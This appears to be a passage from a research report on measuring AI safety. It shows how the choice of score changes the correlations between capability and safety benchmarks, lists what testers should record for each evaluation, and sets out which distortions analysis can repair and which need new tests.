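Gringras used this approach in his study of scaffolds and safety scores. His main set had 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of treating answers that the software couldn't read. A wider exploratory set had 384.

The choice of score alone can reverse a correlation. Wang and colleagues scored R-Judge in four ways and recalculated its correlations with other measures:

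| R-Judge score | With MMLU | With AgentHarm safety | With avoiding blackmail or leaks, adjusted for capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe records labelled safe | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.41 |
| Unsafe records labelled unsafe | +0.40 | −0.05 | −0.46 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| F1, the official score | +0.76 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

The −0.64 trade-off doesn't reappear under any of the four scores, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of score. The values in the last column range from −0.46 to +0.41 and none is statistically significant, so the data don't show even whether that link is positive or negative. The official score is also flawed, because a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

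Every combination of choices has to address the same question. Mixing scores for what the public can get from a model with scores for the knowledge it contains would needlessly widen the range of results. The results also reuse the same models and mostly the same answers, so 36 positive correlations should not be counted as independent confirmations. Reporting the full range and identifying the choice that changes the result most is more useful. *IPMAN* argues that the usual charts make it hard to focus on the choices instead of the estimates.

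### The minimum record for each point

A researcher can try these alternatives only if testers recorded how they got each score. NTI, a non-profit security organisation, and Concordia AI have launched an international working group to write a minimum reporting standard for biology evaluations. They warn that without one, readers may mistake differences in the test set-up for differences between models. SecureBio already promises to disclose details of its assessments, including the scaffold, tools, settings and period of access.

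For a correlation, each point needs at least the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact snapshot, whether it is a base, helpful-only or deployed version, and any known unlearning or data filtering |
| Filters | Whether they were on, and which answers came from a fallback model |
| Refusal count | Full refusals, partial answers and empty responses, counted separately |
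| Budget | Tokens, time, number of attempts and reasoning setting, and whether the score is an average or the best result |
| Scaffold | Its name and version, tools, memory and stopping rules |
| Date | When the test took place, when the developer released the model and when the researcher downloaded the index |
| Family | The developer and, if known, the base model |

Testers should also keep each model's answer to each question wherever security allows. Totals are enough to calculate bounds for refusals, but not to compare two models on the questions that both answered.

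### What analysis can repair

Some distortions need only a new calculation, while others need new tests.

| Distortion | What analysis can do with good records | What requires new measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Calculate bounds | Finding out what the model would have answered |
| Mixed versions | Separate the versions | Testing the same version of every model |
| Removed knowledge | Give results with and without treated models | Comparing each treated model with an untreated twin |
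| Unequal budgets | Rescore long attempts at a lower limit | Extending short attempts |
| Different scaffolds | Analyse each scaffold separately | Running every model in a common scaffold |
| Saturation | Estimate the trend, if it continues in a straight line | Ranking the models at the ceiling |
| Recall used in place of task skill | Set wide limits on the correlation | Measuring task skill in the same models |
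| Hazard questions in the index | Recalculate the index without them | Usually nothing |
| Shared time trend | Adjust for release date | Testing more models from the same period |
| Narrow range | Estimate the wider correlation, if slope and scatter are constant | Testing weaker and stronger models |
| Related models | Widen the interval by resampling developers | Adding models from other developers |

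Most of the analyses in the middle column replace an overconfident number with a wider, more accurate range. An overlapping index is the only problem that can usually be fixed completely, and only if the researcher has each benchmark's scores. For a panel of frontier models, the most useful new tests are probably helpful-only runs in a common scaffold, because refusals and scaffolds can each change a leading model's score by tens of points.

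If nobody recorded a test's settings, testers may be unable to repeat it later, because developers change their safeguards and withdraw old models.
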